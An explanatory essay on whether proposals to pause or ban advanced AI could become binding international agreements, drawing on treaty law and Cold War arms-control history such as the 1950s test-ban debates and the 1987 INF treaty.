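# Whether proposals to pause or ban advanced AI can become binding agreements

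## What would make an AI pause or ban binding

No treaty yet obliges any state to pause or ban the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. President Donald Trump, whose country leads the field, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But the history of arms control shows that unlikely proposals sometimes become binding. In 1981 the United States proposed that both superpowers give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, an offer that few people expected Moscow to accept, and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to destroy all they had. Other proposals on that scale never became more than statements. An AI pause looks unobtainable in 2026 but could go either way. For it to become binding, someone has to propose it,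 a rival has to accept it, negotiators have to rewrite it, legislatures have to approve it, and the parties then have to keep to it.

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to an activity for a fixed time or until some stated condition comes about, like the moratoria on nuclear test explosions that Washington and Moscow have declared at various times. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked for one of each in November 2026, when she urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (American officials now also use "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, so a diplomatic text about SI need not concern superintelligence in the narrower sense.)

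Ansari's proposal is maximal, calling for a complete ban rather than, say, a limit on the size of new systems. Some people make maximal proposals as bargaining positions, asking for more than they expect to get, as when a government asks for a ten-year halt in the hope of getting two. Others make them mainly to signal something about themselves. A party may introduce a bill it knows will fail, for example, so that voters can see where it stands. Readers can rarely tell the motive from the wording alone, because a sincere proposal may look exactly like an insincere one.

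### Forms of commitment

News reports use the word "agreement" for almost anything that two governments announce together. The legal differences are large.

A company's pledge is the weakest form of commitment. Several AI developers have published safety policies for frontier models (the most capable at the time), which tie a model's release or further development to what it can do. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) encourages companies to develop these policies into conditions under which an international agreement could loosen its limits. Currently, a company can rewrite its own policy, and the policy gives foreign governments no right under treaty law to object.

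A state can also make a commitment by unilateral declaration. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992, Washington pledged to withdraw and destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons overseas, and Moscow pledged to take non-strategic nuclear weapons off its surface ships and multipurpose submarines. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) credits these steps with significant cuts in stockpiles, though the two sides had no agreed way to check each other's compliance. Such declarations usually create no legal duty, but the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives Egypt's 1957 declaration on the running of the Suez Canal as an example of one that counted as an international engagement.

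The American and Chinese commitments on AI of 2026 are looser than a joint statement, in which two or more governments put their names to the same words. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the line in January 2022. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, each government published its own account. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must stay under human control, while the American one announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television channel about a further understanding that humans must always take part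 in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. An oral promise can in principle bind a state if both sides mean it to, but outsiders then have no text from which to judge what the two leaders promised.

A politically binding arrangement goes further because it sets out specific actions that the governments expect one another to take. A government that breaks it suffers politically but violates no law. The United States and Russia have run emergency telephone lines, data exchanges and Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under such arrangements. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is similar. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats it as a voluntary confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it has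 no enforcement or verification.

Fella and colleagues think that politically binding agreements may suit AI better than treaties. But they are discussing talks between the United States and Russia about new weapons, and a halt to commercial AI development is a much larger request. They also warn that promises without verification (ways for the parties to check on each other) invite suspicion and accusations of cheating. A government that had stopped one of its most valuable industries in reliance on such a promise would have strong reason to suspect cheating.

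A treaty is the strongest form of binding agreement. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which supplies most of the rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, "governed by international law", whatever its title. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. States often call a document a "declaration" to show that they do not mean to bind themselves, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Fella and colleagues regard treaties as the most stable form of arms control, because leaving one is comparatively difficult, but also as the hardest to achieve.

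### From negotiation to withdrawal

A treaty can stall at almost any point between the first draft and the day it takes effect. A current example is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and would not halt AI development, but a treaty to pause AI would have to pass through the same stages.

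States must first negotiate the text of an agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention took two years to negotiate among its 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless they choose another rule. When only two rivals are negotiating, both must agree, so either can end the talks by refusing a clause. Some negotiations never produce an agreed text, and others succeed only because the negotiators cut whatever the reluctant states disliked.

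Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet establish a state's consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that signed an AI pause and then began the largest training run in history would find it hard to reconcile the run with this duty. The Council of Europe's AI convention has attracted many signatures. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the European Union after a year. Albania signed as late as June 2026, according to the list in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

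Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. After signing, governments have time to obtain approval at home and pass any laws they need, but many texts never get past this stage. In the United States, a treaty under the Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Presidents can instead use an executive agreement, as the United States did for the 1972 limits on strategic offensive weapons, which Congress approved by simple majorities. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification of the AI convention on 15 May 2026. As of September nobody else had ratified it, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly, "Easy to sign, harder to keep"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

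Part of the delay is routine, because parliaments have to vote, ministries have to consult, and lawyers have to compare the text with national law. An article in Portfolio adds a more political reason: once the convention takes effect, a conference of its parties will start to interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, and governments may be in no hurry for that to begin. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the article draws on, describes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mostly as a signal. Signatories already get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty without taking on its full obligations. The same could easily happen with a popular but costly AI pause.

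A treaty begins to bind the states that have consented to it when it enters into force, normally after meeting a condition set in its text. If the text sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent first. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so three members and one more signatory still had to ratify. Some treaties also require consent from a particular category of states. Drafters of an AI pause would have to decide whether to require ratification by both the United States and China. Doing so would let either country delay the treaty indefinitely, but without the requirement, the treaty could take effect among states that train no frontier models.

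Domestic law matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because private companies develop most of the AI. A treaty binds the state, which needs laws that let it stop a company from training a model and officials who can find out whether the company has obeyed. If the legislature fails to pass those laws, the training continues and the state is still in breach, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its own law as an excuse.

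Most arms control treaties let a party leave, usually when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party must first give notice, ranging from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, without breaching it. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give a year's notice. A serious breach by one party also entitles the others to suspend or end a treaty, under stricter conditions when there are more than two parties.

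### Legal force, participation and compliance

When people argue about whether a treaty "worked", they often mean three different things: whether the text is legally binding, whether the states that matter have joined it, and whether those states comply with it. If the answer to one is yes, you can infer little about the other two.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is binding law for its parties, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed it. A hundred states could likewise ratify a treaty against superintelligence without restricting any leading AI company, if the states where those companies operate did not join.

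The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding and has 189 parties, but it has failed to secure compliance. Finke recounts that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted his country had violated it, and that the United States and Russia still accuse each other of doing so. The Paris Agreement on climate change has had trouble with both membership and compliance. The United States has left it, rejoined and given notice of withdrawal again, and by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted national plans that were due that February.

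Governments can also observe limits that no treaty requires, as they did when they reciprocated many of the steps in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. This is the best argument for taking modest AI commitments seriously. But those initiatives came at the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to reduce their arsenals, whereas today's AI powers are trying to build more advanced systems. Finke, who assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would have no technical means of halting each other's training, expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. That seems a weak reason to observe a halt that every party would be tempted to break.

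### Why compute, and why the United States and China

Most drafts of an AI limit aim at training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for a frontier model it occupies many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The quantities hang together in a simple way:

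training compute ≈ number of chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of the chips' capacity in use

An inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can calculate the most training it could have done in a given month, even without seeing the model. Governments can also withhold chips, because they are physical goods. The United States already restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, although it has licensed some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

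A treaty limiting what a model can do is much harder to write than one limiting compute. Finke believes it may one day be possible to limit capabilities, for instance by prohibiting systems that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. But nobody has yet defined a level of capability in terms that a determined developer could not get around, and states may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid. A compute cap avoids these problems, but models would keep improving under it as developers found better data and algorithms. A cap is therefore a partial limit that slows development without halting it.

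An agreement without the United States and China would miss most of the training it was meant to limit, because those two countries have the most capable models. Bessent calls them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, if the United States stopped alone and China continued at its present pace, China would catch up in about seven months. If China stopped alone, it would fall further behind. Other countries could strengthen an agreement, and Finke expects the parties to press outsiders to join.

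## Why governments make proposals they expect to be refused

Governments have often proposed disarmament measures that they expected the other side to turn down. In *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), Nogee, a political scientist, reviewed fourteen years of early Cold War talks between the Soviet Union and the West. He found that every plan from either side combined measures with wide popular appeal and at least one that the other side could not accept, which he called the "joker". The joker forced the other side to reject the whole plan, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier later published a book on the subject, *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962).

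Some jokers, clauses put in a proposal to make the other side refuse it, looked reasonable. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky asked the major powers to cut their troops by a third. Because the Soviet army was much larger than the Western ones, equal percentage cuts would have left the West permanently weaker. The Baruch Plan, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, also had a joker. It required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over the punishment of violators, and Moscow was known to feel strongly about the veto. Nogee doubts that the plan needed this clause, because Western governments could have acted against a violator under the right of self-defence.

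The problem with this account, as Nogee partly admits, is that an unacceptable clause isn't always a trick. It may be a bargaining point, the result of a dispute that ministries didn't settle before the talks, or something the government proposing it really needs. Western governments insisted on inspection because they feared secret Soviet weapons, while Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would carry off their military secrets. Such a demand looks the same as a joker to the side that has to refuse it.

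### What a refused offer can gain

Besides shifting the blame, an offer can calm the proposer's own public. A paper on the nuclear and space talks of the 1980s, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), describes both superpowers as making public proposals that each knew the other would find unacceptable. According to the paper, fruitless talks suited the West because voters could believe that their leaders were pursuing agreements, and nobody had to decide whether to trust Moscow. Soviet negotiators used the talks differently, making offers that appealed to some Western governments and repelled others, then accusing the reluctant governments of bad faith in front of their own voters.

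Arms control can also make an arms build-up easier to justify. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the Kennedy administration won support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could widen the American lead, because the United States was better at the underground testing it still allowed. In private, he assured the West German chancellor that both countries should go on expanding their forces. Both superpowers wanted that treaty, but a refused offer makes a build-up even easier to justify, since the proposer gives up nothing and can present its new weapons as the result of the refusal. When the United States proposed the "zero option" on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, it was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

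Governments also choose terms that would favour them if the other side accepted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) lists advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and notes that states often pursue competitive aims "in the name of peace". According to the reference entry *Arms Control*, Russian governments, which usually lagged in military technology, often called for bans on weapons they did not yet have. American diplomats, whose country often led, tended to call for freezes. Such an offer puts the rival at a disadvantage if it accepts and makes it look unreasonable if it refuses.

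A government that opens with a high demand can later retreat and appear generous. The demand can also become a fixed position. Nogee accepts that the Baruch Plan's clause on the veto may have begun as a bargaining point, but the United States never offered to drop it.

Governments make some offers to test a rival's intentions. British officials saw the West's disarmament concessions of early 1955 partly as such a test. The test works only if a sincere rival would accept the offer. If the offer includes a term designed to be unacceptable, sincere and insincere rivals will both refuse, and the proposer learns nothing about their intentions.

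### The test moratorium that London suggested in 1954

Nuclear testing became a public issue in the spring of 1954. India raised the question of radiation at the UN in April, and a month later alarmed people in the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs, petitioned the UN. The US government was already studying a moratorium on testing, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, about the study on 12 April, according to a declassified American chronology in the online collection of the human rights organisation ICAAD.

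By late May Dulles had doubts about a moratorium. Merchant (1954), the State Department's assistant secretary for Europe, wrote after a visit from the British ambassador that Dulles feared it might hold back American missiles, dampen the enterprise of American scientists, and "boomerang from a propaganda point of view". On 24 June the National Security Council decided that the United States should not agree to a moratorium at that time.

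On 21 October, during talks in Paris, Sir Harold Caccia of the Foreign Office gave Merchant another argument on Eden's behalf: the West could propose a moratorium to the Soviet Union "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage", in the wording of ICAAD's chronology. Dulles rejected the idea on 10 November, when he approved a memorandum by his adviser Gerard Smith that recommended against making the proposal, following a study by several agencies. Ten days later Dulles also persuaded the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, not to propose a moratorium in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

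A declassified American memorandum at the National Security Archive helps to explain the reluctance to take a propaganda victory that seemed to carry no risk. It said that the United States probably led in the design of thermonuclear weapons, but that a moratorium on testing would not protect the lead. Soviet scientists could continue their theoretical work until they had nearly caught up, and Moscow could then break or cancel the moratorium and test the results. Arms control specialists use the term "breakout" for a party's secret or sudden return to a forbidden activity in order to gain a lead. Compared with that danger, the memorandum said, any political benefit would be "transitory".

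A little arithmetic shows how much Caccia's idea depended on a Soviet refusal. Let B be the benefit to the proposer if the rival refuses, L the loss if the rival accepts, and p the probability of acceptance. An insincere offer is worth making only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L)

If acceptance would harm the proposer ten times as much as refusal would help it, the offer makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is below one in eleven. American officials who saw little benefit in a refusal and a large loss in an acceptance therefore needed to be very sure that the offer would be refused.

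They had little reason to be sure that Moscow would refuse. Moscow had at first rejected an Anglo-French disarmament plan, but on 30 September, three weeks before Caccia spoke, it announced that it would accept the plan as the basis for a treaty. Less than seven months after Caccia called acceptance impossible, Moscow itself proposed an end to nuclear tests.

Some American officials thought a moratorium might be worth having for its own sake. In March 1955 Murray argued in his *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (Murray)* to President Dwight Eisenhower that a halt to large thermonuclear tests would prolong the American lead, because American scientists could learn more from small tests than their Soviet counterparts could. At a meeting that year, according to the record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Smith said that if Murray was right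 on the technical points, the propaganda advantages "might prove decisive". In June Eisenhower nevertheless confirmed that the United States would refuse a moratorium except as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. Murray's letter and the memorandum differ on whether a pause preserves the leader's advantage or gives the follower time to catch up, and the same dispute would arise over any pause in AI, where the United States also leads.

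### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

In March and April 1955 the United States, Britain, France and Canada put several disarmament texts before a UN subcommittee, and the Soviet Union turned them down. On 10 May it moved much closer to them, accepting a ceiling of between 1 and 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Nogee calls these virtually the figures the West had proposed in 1952. According to a second American chronology at ICAAD, Moscow also acknowledged that a government could hide the manufacture of nuclear weapons from international inspectors, and it listed an end to nuclear tests among the first steps. The text soon reached American readers as a pamphlet printed in New York, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955).

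The plan also required states to close their military bases on foreign soil. Nogee reads this as a demand to dissolve NATO and its South-East Asian counterpart, and therefore as the "joker", a condition the other side could not accept.

The Western governments neither accepted the plan nor made a counteroffer based on it. Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen his special assistant for disarmament in March, and in his first report, on 26 May, Stassen insisted on effective inspection and protection against surprise attack. In July Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a scheme for mutual aerial inspection, which Moscow refused. The Western powers then withdrew their earlier disarmament proposals until someone could devise an effective inspection system, according to a reference article by EBSCO. In 1956 the United States rejected the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops that the West had once proposed,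 and asked for 2.5 million instead. Stassen argued that Moscow had adopted the Western numbers without their conditions.

Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant their offer. Those who doubt it point to the clause on bases. They can also quote Nikita Khrushchev, who told the Communist Party's Central Committee in July 1955 that the proposals let Moscow take the initiative. But a leader who had just made concessions would probably have told his colleagues this whether or not he meant the offer. Vojtech Mastny has described the view that Khrushchev was really interested in disarmament because he believed the Soviet Union could rely less on military power. Some observers at the time also thought the interest was real. The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet* described a Soviet economy strained by the effort to build nuclear weapons, keep five million men in uniform,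 supply China and raise living standards all at once.

Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, argued, according to Nogee's summary, that Moscow resisted inspection because the West had never offered enough disarmament to make it worthwhile. If he was right, a more ambitious deal might have been easier to reach than a modest one. The British and American archives suggest that Western governments were reluctant to commit to any actual disarmament in this period. They could have tested whether the Soviet offer was sincere by accepting the troop ceilings and asking Moscow to drop the clause on bases. They did not, so its sincerity cannot be determined from the record.

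### How an insincere offer can bind its author

Rivals discount a public offer because a government gives up almost nothing by making it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a message more credible. A leader can sink costs, which means giving up something at once that cannot be recovered, as when a government mobilises troops. A leader can also tie their own hands, which means arranging to suffer a penalty only if they go back on the commitment. For example, voters may punish a president who breaks a public promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because any signal strong enough to convince a rival would be too damaging for a leader who did not mean it.

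Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both costs a government money and makes it more likely to win a war. In his model, bluffing becomes possible again. By contrast, a government that makes an insincere disarmament offer spends almost nothing and does not intend to commit itself, but may discover later that it has.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig uses the term "rhetorical entrapment" for cases where a government cannot drop a position it has argued for in public without losing more credibility than it is willing to lose. His main case is the European Union's enlargement to the east. Several member states expected to lose by it, but for decades they had described European integration as open to all the continent's democracies, and they found it hard to refuse when those democracies applied. These member states belonged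 to the same community as the people who held them to their words. Military rivals don't share a community in this way, so in arms control the pressure has to come mainly from allies, voters and neutral states.

Nuclear testing is an example of something close to entrapment. In February 1955 Eisenhower said that the United States saw nothing to gain from a test ban outside a wider disarmament agreement. American officials also repeatedly cited the lack of reliable inspection as a reason for caution. In November 1955, according to ICAAD's chronology, Dulles said that the United States would accept restrictions on testing if the two sides first agreed to limit nuclear weapons under proper safeguards. On 14 June 1957, the Soviet Union accepted an international commission with control posts on Soviet territory. The United States now agreed to a test ban "in principle", but it added a new condition,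 which Nogee calls the American joker, that the production of nuclear material for weapons must end.

Moscow announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958, and fear of fallout kept the subject before the UN. That October the United States opened talks on a test ban without insisting on the condition it had expected Moscow to refuse, and it officially abandoned the condition early in 1959. The talks ran alongside a pause in testing that lasted until 1961. The US position had changed almost completely in four years. Pressure to stand by its earlier proposals probably doesn't fully explain the change. By November 1959 Eisenhower was writing that the risks of having no agreement might exceed those of imperfect controls, which suggests that he had come to want a ban for its own sake.

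In the dispute over troop numbers, by contrast, the United States abandoned ceilings that the West had published and its rival had adopted, and apparently suffered little for it. The ceilings were part of a complicated package, so Stassen could plausibly say that conditions had changed. Few voters cared about a ceiling of 1.5 million men, whereas many were frightened of fallout. The comparison suggests that a government is easier to hold to an offer when the public cares about the subject and the government has named a single obstacle that its rival can remove. An American president who said that only China's refusal of inspections stood in the way of an AI pause would risk being held to that offer if China accepted them.

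Publicity can force a government to deal with a proposal even when it is plainly insincere. In May 1957 the *New York Times* called the latest Soviet proposals "patently dishonest" but so ingenious that they needed detailed examination, according to the Papers Past report *Press Criticism In U.S*. Once officials have examined an offer, they have to explain which parts they reject and why. The rival can learn from those explanations what it would have to concede.

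Allies add to the pressure because they repeat the offer to their own voters. An ally that has defended an unpopular weapon by saying the other side refused disarmament will be embarrassed if the other side accepts and the government that made the offer hesitates. The offer also gains supporters inside that government. Eisenhower's appointment of Stassen gave disarmament an advocate with direct access to the president, and an official in such a post has his own reasons to keep talks going.

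The rival may also change leaders. A government that feels sure its proposal will be refused is predicting what particular people will do, and the proposal can outlast their time in power. Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors adopted Western positions in 1954 and 1955. The zero option became a treaty only after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

### Signs that a government means its offer

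Fearon's distinction suggests what to look for: actions that a government would be unlikely to take if it expected or wanted a refusal.

Of the signs that a government means its proposal seriously, a detailed draft is the easiest to check. A government that intends to conclude an agreement has to define the forbidden activity, set dates and say what inspectors may see. The Soviet plan of May 1955 asked nuclear states to pledge to end testing, but American officials noted that it contained no safeguards for this step. Writing a detailed draft also forces a government's ministries to settle the internal disputes that, on Nogee's account, produced some of the "jokers", or terms the other side could not accept. For an AI pause, the draft would have to state which training runs must stop and who decides when they may resume. But a government can have lawyers write a good draft at little expense,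 so the draft is weak evidence on its own.

A government's willingness to accept inspection at home is much better evidence that its proposal is sincere. Inspection reveals secrets that the government cannot take back, and accepting it removes the most common excuse for refusing the proposal. The Soviet offer of control posts in 1957 put Washington on the defensive for this reason. The equivalent for AI would be to let foreign inspectors into domestic data centres, or at least to pass a law that allows it.

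Spending is a sunk cost, and it is most convincing as a signal when it buys something of little use without an agreement. In January 1956 Stassen told a Senate subcommittee that the United States lacked the technical means to detect all nuclear tests. A government that wanted a test ban could have responded by paying for better detectors, while one that only wanted a reason to object could have left detection as it was. The amount matters too. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of signal to Fearon's: installment costs, which a government commits to paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at first but can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

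A concession made before the other side has agreed to anything is persuasive if it sets back the side making it. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 gave up little in the short run, although it looked generous. Moscow announced it just after finishing a series of tests and just before an American series began in Nevada, which made the American tests look worse. A company or government that announced a pause in AI training the week after completing its largest model would deserve the same suspicion. The pause would be more persuasive if it came before the training run, or if it continued after a rival had started to catch up.

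## The zero option and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The American offer of November 1981 was eventually followed by a treaty, although by several of these signs it was not serious. President Reagan proposed that the Soviet Union scrap intermediate-range missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the United States canceling missiles that were still two years from deployment. Some of the officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse it, and it did for almost five years. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the offer.

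### NATO's decision of 1979

The Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20 missile in 1976. It was mobile, carried three nuclear warheads and could hit almost any target in Western Europe, but not the mainland of the United States. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, feared that it would separate Europe's security from America's, a danger strategists called "decoupling". If the Soviet Union threatened Europe alone, an American president might hesitate to answer with long-range weapons for fear of inviting an attack on American cities.

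On 12 December 1979 the NATO governments, apart from France, responded with a plan known as the dual-track decision. At the end of 1983 they would begin to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles across five countries. In the meantime the United States would offer Moscow talks, and NATO would review its needs in light of the results. Cruise missiles fly low and take a long time to arrive, but a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in 15 to 20 minutes by NATO's estimate and in five to eight by Moscow's.

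The ministers left open whether talks could reduce the new deployment to zero. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, the governments had concluded that they needed the missiles but lacked the political will to rule out zero. A report that became part of the decision stated that the need for new missiles stood "on its own, independent from arms control". The public communiqué omitted or adjusted parts of this strategic case, so voters could reasonably think NATO wanted the missiles only because of the SS-20.

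Under Schmidt's argument, NATO could accept zero, because if the Soviet missiles were the problem, removing them would solve it. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official, disagreed. He thought NATO had too little between its battlefield nuclear weapons and the long-range forces whose use would start an all-out nuclear war, and that gap would remain even if every SS-20 disappeared. Few people outside the ministries followed this dispute, but it explains why some governments were later so unhappy when they got the zero option they had asked for.

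### Who wanted the offer in 1981

The pressure for the zero option came largely from Bonn. Geiger recounts in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, lobbied for it throughout 1981. A mass peace movement opposed the new missiles and had supporters in both governing parties. The two men hoped that offering to cancel the whole deployment would weaken the protests.

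The zero option's main sponsors in Washington had nearly the opposite aim. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, was sceptical of arms control and thought the new missiles too few to justify the political trouble of deploying them. He saw zero as a way to call Moscow's bluff and to commit the Europeans to deployment once the talks had failed, according to Oliver Barton's chapter in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the National Security Council on 13 October 1981 that if the Soviets refused the zero option, "they would take the blame for its rejection", and the Europeans would have no real alternative to the new missiles.

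Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that zero was no basis for negotiation and suggested asking for "the lowest possible number". The allies had already settled on a similar position, which they called "zero plus", with elimination as the ultimate goal but NATO willing to consider equal numbers above zero. Reagan chose the strict version and announced it on 18 November. The State Department had assured British diplomats that this would not happen, and they found out the same day.

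Several people involved expected Moscow to refuse. Thomas Graham, who represented the US arms control agency on the negotiating team, told ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that the offer was seen as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Peter Swiers of the State Department recalled that the delegation's original instructions, drafted with major input from Perle, were to present the offer, say thank you when Moscow turned it down, and go home. Someone then added an instruction to listen to what the Soviets had to say, which kept the talks going. Both men spoke many years later and neither shared Perle's outlook, but the minutes of Weinberger's remarks support their accounts.

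The minutes also show that Weinberger had considered the possibility that Moscow would agree, which he said would restore the balance the West had lost. Reagan seems to have wanted Moscow to accept. Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that the president detested nuclear weapons and saw his military build-up as a way to negotiate them away, and that most of his supporters and critics failed to notice this. Reagan could therefore support the offer in the hope that Moscow would accept it, even though Perle supported it because he counted on a refusal.

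This offer was also much safer for its sponsors than the test moratorium that London had suggested in 1954. Perle had little use for the missiles, so the offer made sense to him whether or not Moscow accepted it. Quinlan and his colleagues stood to lose a great deal if it did. British officials went along mainly because Washington had promised to keep Britain's own nuclear weapons out of the talks. On 17 November 1981 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher expressed misgivings about the zero option in a private briefing, and the next day she publicly welcomed it as "a most important initiative".

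### The walk in the woods and the Soviet walkout

The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 and soon stalled. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option and proposed equal numbers, with British and French missiles counted on the Western side, which the United States refused. The Soviet position was understandable, since the zero option required Moscow to give up a large lead in exchange for the cancellation of American missiles that were not yet in Europe. Soviet leaders also hoped that protesters would keep those missiles out without Soviet concessions.

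In the summer of 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods above Geneva. As Graham remembered it, the United States would give up the Pershing II, which Moscow feared most, but deploy cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would keep an equal number of SS-20s, and British and French weapons would not count. Nitze had gone well beyond an ambassador's usual role.

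In Washington the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first favoured the deal, and Reagan was inclined to accept it. Perle had been out of town, and when he found out about the deal he had Weinberger ask for another meeting. Weinberger attacked the deal there, and Reagan turned it down. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver". When the talks resumed, neither Nitze nor Kvitsinsky brought the deal up again.

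Graham thought the deal would have settled the matter on very favourable terms. Swiers, though no admirer of Perle, thought it deficient, partly because nobody could reliably count the mobile missiles it allowed. He also worried about the allies. In the 1970s Schmidt had reluctantly backed an American plan for a neutron bomb, and President Jimmy Carter had then abandoned it, leaving Schmidt exposed. By 1982 the allies had publicly committed themselves to zero at American insistence, and Swiers told his colleagues that "we cannot do this again". The offer had become hard to drop less than a year after Reagan's speech.

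A 1983 Defense Department paper gave another reason for keeping the zero option. It argued that European opponents of the missiles were interested in the talks because they might lead to zero, and would lose interest if Washington abandoned that goal. The United States offered interim solutions that year, partly at the request of West Germany's new chancellor, Helmut Kohl, but kept zero as its aim.

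None of this produced an agreement. On 22 November 1983, the parliament in Bonn reaffirmed the deployment, although more than four million West Germans had signed an appeal against the missiles. The first Pershing IIs arrived within hours, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

### What changed between 1985 and 1987

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The first stage would include removing Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

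This plan began much like the American one. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, also writing in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and his staff. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev reports that the drafters thought American acceptance almost impossible and expected to gain propaganda points. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and his generals found it harder to oppose deep cuts afterwards because they had written it themselves. Reagan also took it seriously, writing in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". But his allies and much of his government disliked the plan, and his reply dealt only with the intermediate-range missiles.

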